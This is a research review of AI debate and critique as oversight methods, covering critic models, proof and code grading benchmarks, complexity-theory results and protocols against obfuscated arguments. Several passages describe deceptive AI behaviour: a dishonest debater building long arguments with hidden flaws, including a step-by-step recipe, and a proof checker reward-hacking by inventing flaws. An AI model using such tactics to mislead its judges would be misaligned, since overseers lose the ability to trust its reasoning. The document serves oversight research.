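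They regard this "search effect" as a real advantage of having a person check critiques. In debate it is one, because a critic can propose a flaw without being sure the answer is wrong and let the judge check. But the calculation assumes a checker who never accepts a false critique. A judge who sometimes does may reject right answers when a critic attacks them.

Critics may also find flaws that people don't yet know to label. If nobody has discovered a common type of security hole, people will label code that contains it as safe, and a discriminator trained on those labels will learn to accept it. A critic could still point out the hole, and people might then see that it is real. So a critic could, in principle, help people improve the labels.

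### Critiques that help people, and critiques that mislead them

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether critiques help people find flaws. They asked some people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and to record what the flaw was. Other people then looked for flaws in the summaries, and found the intended one 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when they could see eight critiques written by a model.

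Recording the flaw in advance lets researchers check whether a critique has found a real flaw, which is difficult in most studies of critique. People who saw the model's critiques also criticised more of the ordinary summaries written by the model (78%, compared with 54% without help) and gave them lower ratings. The critiques could have helped people notice real flaws, or persuaded them that good summaries were flawed. As Saunders and colleagues acknowledge, misleading critiques of good answers may look just like good critiques of bad ones.

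The people who wrote the deliberately flawed summaries judged whether each criticism of them was valid. With help, 71% of criticisms were valid, compared with 73% without. But people with help made more criticisms, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to about 0.4. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the criticisms are used, because a writer revising a summary can ignore the invalid ones, but a judge who believes them may reject a good answer.

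### Early critics of code and reasoning

OpenAI researchers continued this work with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to comment on faulty code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and explain each one. CriticGPT found more of these bugs than paid human reviewers, who spent about 50 minutes on a typical example.

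CriticGPT also invented more bugs than the reviewers did and raised more trivial complaints. Longer critiques were more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as thorough as the originals and had fewer false claims. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between missed bugs and false ones, but they didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

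Inserted bugs are also a limited test of critique because someone has already explained each one, so the test leaves out flaws that are hard to put into words. McAleese and colleagues say they did not investigate bugs that are spread over many lines and hard to locate or explain. A discriminator would be most likely to outperform a critic on those bugs.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) asked models to find the first mistake in step-by-step solutions to simple tasks. In one solution, a model sorting words alphabetically left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. People with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were, but GPT-4, the best model tested, was right only 52.9% of the time. Models could often correct a mistake once they were told where it was.

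GPT-4 was poor at detecting wrong answers as well as at locating mistakes. Tyen and colleagues tested whether it could tell which solutions had a wrong final answer. With the prompting method that worked best for locating mistakes, it got a weighted F1 score of 76 to 86 on the five tasks. Calling every solution wrong would have scored 78.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate errors in maths solutions even when they were given a correct solution.

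### Breaking a program that looks right

Programs allow a stricter test of critique, because a critic can prove a program wrong by finding an input on which it fails. Running the program on that input shows whether the critic is right, however persuasive or vague the explanation is.

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, collected 324 incorrect programs from programming contests. They favoured programs that had passed many tests, and removed those that random inputs could easily break. Given the problem and one of these programs, a model had to write code that produced a valid input on which the program gave the wrong output. Since every program was wrong, the model had to show an error, not decide whether there was one.

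OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded on less than 9% of the programs in the main tests. Sinha and colleagues estimated from its contest rating that it could solve about 48% of the same problems from scratch. Showing it a correct program raised its success rate only from 8.6% to 9.3%. They conclude that finding fault with a subtly wrong solution can be harder for a model than solving the problem. That seems right for these models, but the gap is partly due to their selecting programs whose errors were hard to expose without also selecting problems that were hard to solve.

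Newer models do far better on similar tests. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models for both a verdict on each program and an input that breaks it. One test used 1,046 faulty programs that had passed an online judge's standard tests before users found inputs that broke them. Another used hard problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), with twice as many faulty programs as correct ones. The table gives the results in per cent, for models without tools unless noted.

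| Model | Faulty programs called wrong | Faulty programs broken | USACO: verdicts that were right | USACO: faulty programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 87.6 | 10.9 | 64.6 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B with tools | 67.4 | 31.5 | 65.3 | 45.9 |
| The same model with tools, after training | 83.4 | 50.7 | 84.5 | 79.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.8 | 57.3 | 80.6 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.7 | 67.1 | 82.4 | 87.6 |
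| Best model tested | 89.9 | 77.0 | 90.8 | 92.0 |

In Sinha and colleagues' study, the two best models broke only about 4% of the programs that had passed all the original tests before a competitor broke them. The best model in the table broke 77% of such programs. The programs come from different contests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a difference this large is good evidence of progress.

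In the first row, Qwen3.6-35B called 87.6% of the faulty programs wrong but broke only 10.9%. Much of this apparent gap between detecting errors and showing them probably comes from a tendency to call programs wrong whether or not they are. Every program in that test was faulty, so a model that always answered "wrong" would have scored 100%. On the USACO problems, always answering "wrong" would have scored about 67%, slightly more than Qwen3.6-35B did. If Qwen3.6-35B rejected faulty programs there at the same 87.6% rate, it accepted fewer than one in five of the correct ones.

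For the strongest models, the gap between how often they call a program wrong and how often they can make it fail is much smaller, about 9 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 13 for the best model. Some of the remaining gap may also come from models guessing correctly that a program is wrong without finding the error.

Even strong models sometimes say that correct programs are wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 found inputs that broke 87.6% of the faulty USACO programs, so it must have called at least that many wrong. Since only 82.4% of its verdicts were right, it must also have rejected roughly 28% or more of the correct programs. A judge who runs the proposed inputs can catch these false accusations, because correct programs handle the inputs correctly, but a judge who hears only the verdict has no such check.

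Finding errors in real software is a similar task. In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), models looked for inputs that would crash open-source programs with known vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, found a crash in 60 of 77 cases. In 13 cases, no model found a crash, although each program had a confirmed bug.

### Right verdicts on proofs, with the wrong reasons

No program can run a proof written in ordinary language, so a critic has to explain the flaw in words. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade 888 proofs, at university level and above, that other models had written. Experts had marked the errors in each proof. The researchers first scored the models' verdicts alone, then scored them again, counting a rejection as correct only if the model's reasons also matched the experts'. The table shows the results in per cent.

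| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

On average, the models' rejection rate for invalid proofs fell by 12.3 points when rejections counted only if the reasons were right. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections failed this test. The share was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.8, but it had rejected only 37.9% of the invalid proofs, so GPT-5.5 still correctly explained more errors overall.

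Another language model judged whether the reasons matched, and it agreed with experts 96.7% of the time. A model could also have found a real error that the experts hadn't recorded, though they examined every proof in full to make this less likely. The drop is so large that these problems probably don't account for it. Models released since then may do better, but the shortfall clearly remained in mid-2026.

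False critiques were common too. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict and treated ordinary omissions or harmless choices of notation as serious errors. Such complaints are harder for a judge to dismiss than an invented error, because the omission is real and the judge has to decide whether it matters. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes the same tendency in a system that checked its own olympiad proofs. The errors that its checker called critical weren't always critical, though they almost always needed some revision. This is fine for improving a proof but not for deciding whether it is right.

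### When there are only two possible verdicts

A model can easily be right for the wrong reasons when it has only two verdicts to choose from. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models often chose the better of two responses but gave a flawed critique. When models solved maths problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely, they very rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

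*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reasons for preferring one of two responses with those of human experts, and measured how many of the experts' reasons each model also gave. In one example, a user wanted advertisements for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Experts preferred the second response because the first was too long and left out the app's name. Both o3 and o3-mini also preferred the second response. But o3 counted the characters and identified the missing name, while o3-mini praised the second response for its emoji and for the promise of fewer than 100 characters in its heading.

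Across the whole test, o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the experts' reasons. Even the best models matched only about 40%. This measure is harsher than the one for proofs, because people can prefer a response for many good reasons and experts list only some of them, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that the other 60% of a model's reasons were false. The difference between o3 and o3-mini is better evidence, because both were scored against the same list.

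### Training for reasons

If training rewards only the verdict, a model has little incentive to find the actual flaw. Deng and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.6-35B on a training set in which 85% of the programs were faulty. The model nearly stopped testing programs, and its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to fewer than one. Its reward rose, but its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. It had probably learned to favour the more common verdict.

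They then changed the reward so that most of it depended on producing an input that broke the program. The model trained with this reward, shown in the table above, broke many more programs and also gave more accurate verdicts.

Rewarding reasons is harder when no program can check them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a proof checker that could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing a flaw to justify it. The developers added another model to check whether the stated flaws existed and justified the score. Kong and colleagues found that a checker rewarded only for its verdicts rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs, while one also rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1%. This comparison used only 94 proofs, so the difference may be partly chance. Wang and colleagues found that training on verdicts alone made models' reasons match the experts' less well, while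 rewarding both verdicts and reasons raised the match from 25% to 37%.

All of these rewards depended on expert notes or on a correct program to compare with, and a debate judge has neither.

The best critique for a judge may also differ from the best critique for an author. Deng and colleagues gave models a verdict on a faulty program, along with either a written diagnosis or code that produced an input to break it. On the hardest problems, GPT-OSS-120B's revised programs averaged 32.8 out of 100 with the diagnosis and 26.3 with the input. A diagnosis can tell an author what to change, but the input is more useful to a judge, who can run the program on it without understanding how the program works.

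Detecting a wrong answer and showing what is wrong often go together. Three competitive programmers reviewed 400 of the trained model's diagnoses. For programs that compiled, the model had produced a working counterexample with 71.6% of its correct diagnoses, but only 10.3% of its wrong or empty ones. A working counterexample is therefore a good sign that the model understood the flaw, though it may also have understood the flaw without producing one.

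### What a judge can do with an unexplained verdict

In a debate, an unexplained verdict is just another assertion. If Bob says that Alice's answer is wrong and Alice says that it is right, the judge can only decide whom to trust, even if Bob's private judgement is excellent.

The judge could look at Bob's record, but it may be a poor guide to the harder questions that debate is for. Even if Bob had been right 95% of the time on questions with known answers, those were questions that people could check. And like the gullible judge in the earlier example, a judge who accepted his unexplained objections would teach him to object to everything.

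The proof results give a rough estimate of how much debate loses when a critic detects errors it can't explain. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs but correctly explained the error in only 55.1% of all invalid proofs. The careful judge from the earlier example accepts 90% of real flaws and 30% of false objections, a difference of 60 percentage points. If GPT-5.5 could explain every error it detected, this judge would reject wrong answers 44 points more often than right ones (73.3% × 60). With only the errors it can explain, the difference falls to 33 points (55.1% × 60). Debate therefore needs a critic that can explain flaws in a way the judge can check, and a critic's accuracy at spotting wrong answers can overstate how often it will do so.

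## Does complexity theory predict the gaps measured in models?

A finished Sudoku grid is easy to check, even if the puzzle took an hour to solve. Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems take, defines this contrast exactly. Researchers often appeal to it when they expect models to check answers better than they produce them, and Irving and colleagues used it to support debate. But the definitions describe how much work checking takes, not how accurate the checker is, and they predict the measured gaps only loosely.

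### Checking with a certificate

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. For an input of size 50, n³ is 125,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁵. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm always answers correctly.

NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. For the question "Can this Sudoku be completed?", the certificate is a completed grid. For 3-SAT, the logic puzzle from the previous section, it is a choice of true or false for each letter that makes every clause true. If the answer is "no", the checker rejects every proposed certificate.

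Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem doesn't need the certificate. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. It was still open in December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine. Most computer scientists expect that some NP problems are not in P, but nobody has proved that large Sudokus take a long time to solve.

A claim may be easy to verify when its denial is not, because a "no" answer may lack a short certificate. One can show that a 3-SAT formula has a solution by presenting it, but showing that a formula has no solution requires ruling out every possible setting of its variables. Known methods do this much faster than trying the settings one by one, but nobody has found a form of evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm could always check.

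A measured gap compares how often a model errs on a fixed set of problems, whereas polynomial time limits how fast running time grows as problems get larger. The verifier also usually has no certificate. If the proposed answer to a competition problem is "204", the number contains no evidence that it is right, so the verifier may have to solve the problem again. A written solution contains more evidence, but a model can misread it, unlike the checker in the definition of NP, which never makes a mistake.

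A theorem about how a problem's difficulty grows with its size may not establish how hard the problem is at any particular size. In November 2026 Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof concerns the permanent, which has the same formula as the determinant of a matrix but with every minus sign changed to plus. Computing the permanent of an n-by-n matrix with additions and multiplications takes at least 2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)) operations for some positive constant c, which eventually exceeds any polynomial. According to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound later the same day. Neither bound establishes how hard it is to compute a 10-by-10 permanent. Likewise, a proof of P ≠ NP would not change any of the gaps in the earlier sections.

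### An easy check that small models fail

If the amount of computation needed for checking determined the measured gaps, Sudoku should produce large ones. Song and colleagues tested this with 288 puzzles on 4-by-4 grids, each with a single solution. To check a completed grid, a model had to confirm that every row, column and box contained four different digits and that the original clues were unchanged. The models reasoned in writing for both solving and checking.

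| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy when solving | Self-gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.66% | −0.09 |
| 1.5B | 0.62% | 0.04 |
| 7B | 2.09% | −0.07 |
| 72B | 8.82% | 16.99 |

On Sudoku, the three smaller models gained nothing from checking, while the 72B model nearly tripled its accuracy. But the 7B model gained several points on maths problems, which have no equally simple check. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a Sudoku still takes some reasoning and planning, and that the models had probably seen many checks of maths solutions in training but few of Sudoku grids. They call this explanation mostly post hoc.

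The small models' low accuracy explains part of the difference. When only 2% of grids are right, most of the grids that even a fairly good checker keeps will be wrong. By a rough estimate that pools the puzzles, the 72B model kept right grids about 3.6 times as often as wrong ones, while the 7B model kept both about equally often. With a checker as good as the 72B model, the 7B model would have gained about 5 points. So the jump from zero to 17 exaggerates the difference in checking skill, although the 7B model seems to have had no such skill.

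After the 72B model checked its work, only about 26% of the grids it kept were right. A short program that applied the rules would have kept no wrong grids. An easy check therefore helps only if the verifier can carry it out reliably. These models date from 2024, and current ones may check such small grids perfectly, but complexity theory makes the same prediction for both.

### Gains without certificates

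Lu and colleagues found results that fit the theory better. On average across their models, verifier gains were higher on Sudoku and 3-SAT than on tests of general or scientific knowledge. They point out that Sudoku and 3-SAT solutions take far less time to check than to find.

But gains were also high on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and AIME. Their answers are single numbers, which don't show how they were reached, so a certificate in the sense of NP can't be what makes these problems easier for models to check. Models may have been trained more on maths, or they may make scattered mistakes that a second attempt is unlikely to repeat.

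Matrix multiplication was in the group with lower gains. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a shortcut for checking matrix products in the 1970s, although Lu and colleagues say that checking them offers "no such shortcut". To check whether A × B = C, his method multiplies B by a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by r. If the two columns differ, C is wrong.

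For example, take

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], and a proposed product C = [19 22; 43 51],

where a semicolon starts a new row. The last entry should be 50. If r is (1, 1), then B × r is (11, 15) and A times that is (41, 93). But C × r is (41, 94), so C is wrong. If r is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the error escapes, because r has multiplied the faulty entry by zero.

A random r catches any wrong product at least half the time. Switching the digit in r that multiplies a wrong entry in C changes the two sides of the comparison by different amounts, so they can agree for at most one of the two digits. After ten independent tries, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 1,024.

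For n-by-n matrices, the test takes about 3n² multiplications, while calculating the product the ordinary way takes n³. That is 30,000 instead of a million for 100-by-100 matrices, but for 3-by-3 matrices both methods take 27.

A model may not use a fast check even when one exists. A model that is given a matrix product and told to reason step by step will probably recalculate some of the entries, so its measured gain from checking would reflect that method rather than the best one available. A model that can write and run code might do much better, because the program wouldn't make arithmetic mistakes.

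### How far perfect debaters could get

Irving and colleagues apply complexity theory to debate by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H and asking which questions H could settle by judging debates between perfect debaters.

If H answers the question q alone, it can settle the questions in P. If Alice may supply a statement x, the answer is "yes" when some x makes H(q, x) true, which gives NP. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice needs an x that survives every reply:

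there exists x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) is true.

In each further round, Alice needs a statement that works whatever Bob says next.

| Statements in the debate | When the answer is "yes" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The judge says so unaided | P |
| 1 | Alice has a statement the judge accepts | NP |
| 2 | Alice has a statement that survives every reply by Bob | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | Alice can win whatever Bob says at each turn | PSPACE |

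PSPACE contains every question that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer. The proof is short because textbooks already show that any PSPACE question can be written as a chain of alternating choices, which the debaters then make.

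Debate also handles claims that lack short certificates. If Alice claims that a 3-SAT formula has no solution, she doesn't have to rule out every setting of the variables. Bob wins by presenting a solution if there is one, and a perfect Bob will always find it.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. She must give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to 19. She gives the correct count of 11 for the numbers up to 32, so she has to claim 8 for the rest, where there are only 7. Bob points to the second half, and Alice must split that in two. They continue until one number is left.

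| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 18 | 19 |
| 33–64 | 7 | 8 |
| 49–64 | 3 | 4 |
| 49–56 | 1 | 2 |
| 49–52 | 0 | 1 |
| 49–50 | 0 | 1 |
| 49 | 0 | 1 |

The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and check whether 49 is prime. It is 7 × 7, so Alice loses. If she had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to. Doubling the range adds only one more split, so a dispute about the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 splits.

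Bob has the harder job because he must know the true count in each half to tell which claimed count is false. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes up to 2ⁿ takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which is about 10¹⁵ when n is 100 and 10³⁰ when n is 200. The theorem doesn't account for this computation because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

The theorem also assumes that both debaters play optimally and that the judge never errs. It lets us choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas human judges come with whatever abilities they have. Irving and colleagues say that these arguments "are analogies only" and that they don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem shows that a weak judge need not limit what debate can achieve in principle, but not that real debaters will achieve it.

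Later work reduced the judge's workload further. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits of a debate the judge must read. One debater writes down every intermediate result of a calculation, the other points to one that doesn't follow, and the judge checks only that one. For a circuit with a million logic gates, the judge needs about 23 bits, 20 to identify the disputed gate and three to check it. This saves a lot of human time, but the debaters in this setup are still all-powerful.

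### When nobody can find the flaw

Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people, many about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. This is the obfuscated arguments problem mentioned earlier.

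Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false. The honest debater knows this but can't say which claim to attack, because anyone who could reliably choose correctly for each X could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range.

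The judge could probably learn to distrust this argument, since it requires something everyone knows to be hard. Barnes and Christiano worry more about cases where the honest argument is also long and fragile. The dishonest debater can then say of it, "I don't know which step is wrong, but one of them must be." Checking a step will rarely show the judge which argument is honest, because every step in the honest one is right and so are nearly all the steps in the dishonest one.

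The method for building such arguments is fairly general:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a related claim that would probably be true if your answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong.
3. Argue that this claim is true and that it supports your answer.
4. Repeat for the new claim.

After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost any claim. In the physics debates, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small point to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano think that requirement is probably unreasonable.

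Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If each claim splits into ten and the debate goes three levels deep, there are 1,000 endpoints, so an honest debater who guesses at each level finds a single flaw once in 1,000 debates. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions that the honest debater could verify with its own resources. These conclusions form a far smaller class than PSPACE.

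They don't report how often these arguments would arise if models trained against each other. Their evidence comes from people, some of whom were looking for weaknesses in the rules. But training that rewards wins would favor the same strategy.

### Writing the whole argument down

One solution is to require Alice to write out every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that an honest debater can then win with polynomial work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the full argument has T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T log T steps, and the judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however large T is.

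The proof treats human judgement as an "oracle", which answers questions without revealing how. Alice writes out the whole argument, including the answers she expects people to give. Bob can point to any step, and people judge only that step. He no longer has to search through claims whose details Alice has left unstated.

People don't always agree, so the researchers also cover judgements that vary at random. In their example, a model reviews studies of caffeine and learning, with instructions to leave out any that have clear flaws. Alice leaves one out and predicts that 75% of people would call it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, people rate the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

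The number of human ratings is constant in the sense that it doesn't depend on the length of the review, but it does depend on K, a measure of how much a change in people's judgements can change the final answer. When K is 1, the published protocol requires a match to within about 0.17 percentage points and roughly 20 million ratings. A proof doesn't need efficient constants, so a practical version might need far fewer ratings.

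The more basic limitation is that someone must be able to write the full argument in steps people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may reach an answer through a short calculation whose human-readable version is too long to produce. Splitting the argument up and exploring only part of it would avoid having to write it all out, but it brings back the obfuscated arguments problem. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. The paper leaves open what happens if people are systematically wrong about some questions.

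### Letting the critic be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debates. Bob now only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, instead of finding the flaw.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice breaks the question into smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for those claims.
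4. Alice picks a claim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach something a person can judge.

Alice gets a larger reward when Bob's error is larger, but only if she gets its direction right. The protocol also compares Bob's estimates from one round to the next, so he can't deny a claim and then accept everything that supports it.

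Suppose Alice gives ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. If Alice picks a true one, as she probably will, Bob's estimate is only 10 points off, so she gains little. If she uses the same trick again inside that claim, his error shrinks to about one point. Bob can therefore defeat an obfuscated argument by assigning probabilities that reflect his uncertainty. To beat him, Alice must know something about where the flaw is or isn't.

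Under the theorem, an honest Alice can earn a minimum reward against any Bob, provided she can answer all the smaller claims and her argument is stable. For any dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her average reward low, even if her argument is unstable. The theorem covers problems for which both "yes" and "no" have proofs that someone could check with access to human judgement, so it also excludes problems where "no" has no such proof.

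The number ρ limits how sensitive a stable argument's conclusion can be to errors in individual claims. If each claim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of changing. Suppose two thirds of a large set of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100. If exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong but the proof always fails.

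So an honest Alice may lose with a correct but fragile proof. The researchers accept this because their protocol can't distinguish such a proof from an obfuscated argument. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a proof-checking language, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

An early version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the definition by using the overall probability of each claim.

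Bob needs "not too much" more computing power than Alice, but how much depends on the number of claims she makes per round. For q claims, the bound on his work includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two claims, 32,768 for five and about a billion for ten. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its method for constructing him requires the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar Bob.

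### Results from 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a protocol in which honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. This is a stronger guarantee than that of the prover-estimator protocol, where Bob's winning strategy against a dishonest Alice may depend on hers in a complicated way.

The same work proves that a protocol treating human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρᵈ queries to have a reasonable chance of finding a flawed claim, where d is the number of levels in the argument. That is about 1,000 queries when ρ is 4 and the argument has five levels, and about 10,000 when ρ is 100 and it has only two. A better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people judge, which earlier theories of debate did not assume.

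In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the second debater because they doubt that two models will have equal abilities and that one of them will be truthful. In their protocols, a single model convinces a verifier who checks a small sample of the human judgements behind the model's answer.

This works if the answer stays the same when a small share of those judgements is wrong. If 1% of them can be wrong without changing the answer, the verifier checks a number proportional to 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100, times factors that depend on the protocol. Chen and her co-authors also cover judgements with a particular algebraic structure. No such method can work for every calculation, because the verifier may have to check every judgement if the answer depends on all of them being right. Prover-estimator debate also has difficulty with fragile arguments like these.

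### Two equal gaps with very different costs

All these results about debaters with limited computing power concern how much computation an honest debater needs to win. Even the largest possible accuracy gap doesn't measure this.

Suppose a generator calls each of 1,000 numbers prime, and half of them are. A verifier runs a standard primality test, which is almost never wrong, and accepts only the primes. The accuracy of the accepted answers rises from 50% to 100%, a verifier gain of 50 percentage points.

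In one version of the test, every composite number is divisible by 3. If Alice claims that one is prime, Bob names 3 as a factor and the judge divides to check. In another version, every composite is the product of two huge primes, as in RSA-2048. The verifier gain is still 50 points, and Bob still knows whenever Alice is wrong. But if the original rules make him find the false step in her list of ranges that supposedly contain no factors, he may need more computing power than anyone has.

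## Which measurement predicts whether debate helps a weaker judge?

A developer who wants to use debate needs to know in advance whether a critic will make a particular judge more accurate. Elasky and colleagues compared two possible predictors in debates between five pairs of models: the strong model's self-gap, and how much better the strong model marks a set of answers than the judge does alone.

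### A critic that may agree

In this form of debate, a strong model proposes an answer, and a critic, which is another copy of the same model, decides whether it agrees. The two then exchange speeches, and a weaker judge rules on whether the answer is correct. The judge also sees the problem and the answer, so the debaters have no evidence that the judge lacks.

In the original debate game of Irving and colleagues, one agent's win is the other's loss. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, both agents can win if the answer is right and the critic agrees, so the critic has little reason to attack a right answer. A commenter on the post objected that this sounds less like adversarial debate than "a scaffolded grader". That seems fair, because the experiments measure how much a weak judge gains from a strong model's sincere opinion, which is probably easier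 to use than the arguments of a critic that is trying to win.

In the main baseline, consultancy, the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic. In a simpler baseline, the judge sees only the problem and the answer. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Programs can check answers to both, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right. The last column below gives the change in the judge's macro-F1, in hundredths, when debate replaced consultancy.

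| Task | Strong model | Judge | Strong model solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

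Debate helped the first three judges a lot, although a simpler prompt cut the first judge's gain to 7.3 points. The last two judges showed no clear change, but the study could have missed gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

The judge's own solving ability does not explain how much debate helps. Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight and gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B solved most of its problems and gained almost nothing.

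Debate helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash accepted a wrong answer in 18.3% of all cases after consultancy and 8.3% after debate. It hardly ever rejected a right answer in either format. Opus 4.5, by contrast, rejected about a third of the right answers when it saw only the answer, perhaps because it could not solve most of the puzzles itself. Seeing the critic's opening statement raised Opus's acceptance of right answers by 33 percentage points and of wrong ones by 8.5.

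Debate also uses more computation than consultancy, but the extra computation does not explain its gain on the programming problems. Adding a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own answer, made no clear difference to Qwen3.5-35B's judging and made Qwen3-4B a worse judge.

### The self-gap and the critic's margin

All five strong models had a positive self-gap, so a positive self-gap can't tell a developer which judges will benefit.

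Elasky and colleagues propose a different measurement, the critic's margin:

critic's margin = critic's macro-F1 − judge's macro-F1 without a critic.

The critic is a copy of the proposer, so its score measures how well the strong model marks its own answers. The judge's score measures how well a weaker model marks those same answers. The margin depends on both scores, whereas the self-gap does not involve the judge.

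In the gpt-oss pair, the larger model solves 67.7% of the problems and correctly judges whether its own answers are right 79.8% of the time, a self-gap of 12 points. The smaller model, judging alone, is correct about the larger model's answers 83.3% of the time. So despite its self-gap, the larger model, which acts as the critic, is worse than the judge at telling which of its answers are right.

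The next table gives both measurements for each pair, calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong verdicts. The last column is the change in macro-F1 when the judge sees the critic's opening statement as well as the answer.

| Strong model and judge | Self-gap | Critic's margin | Gain from the critic's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 16 | 19 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 28 | 18 | +17.7 |
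| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 18 | 12 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 12 | −6 | −1.6 |
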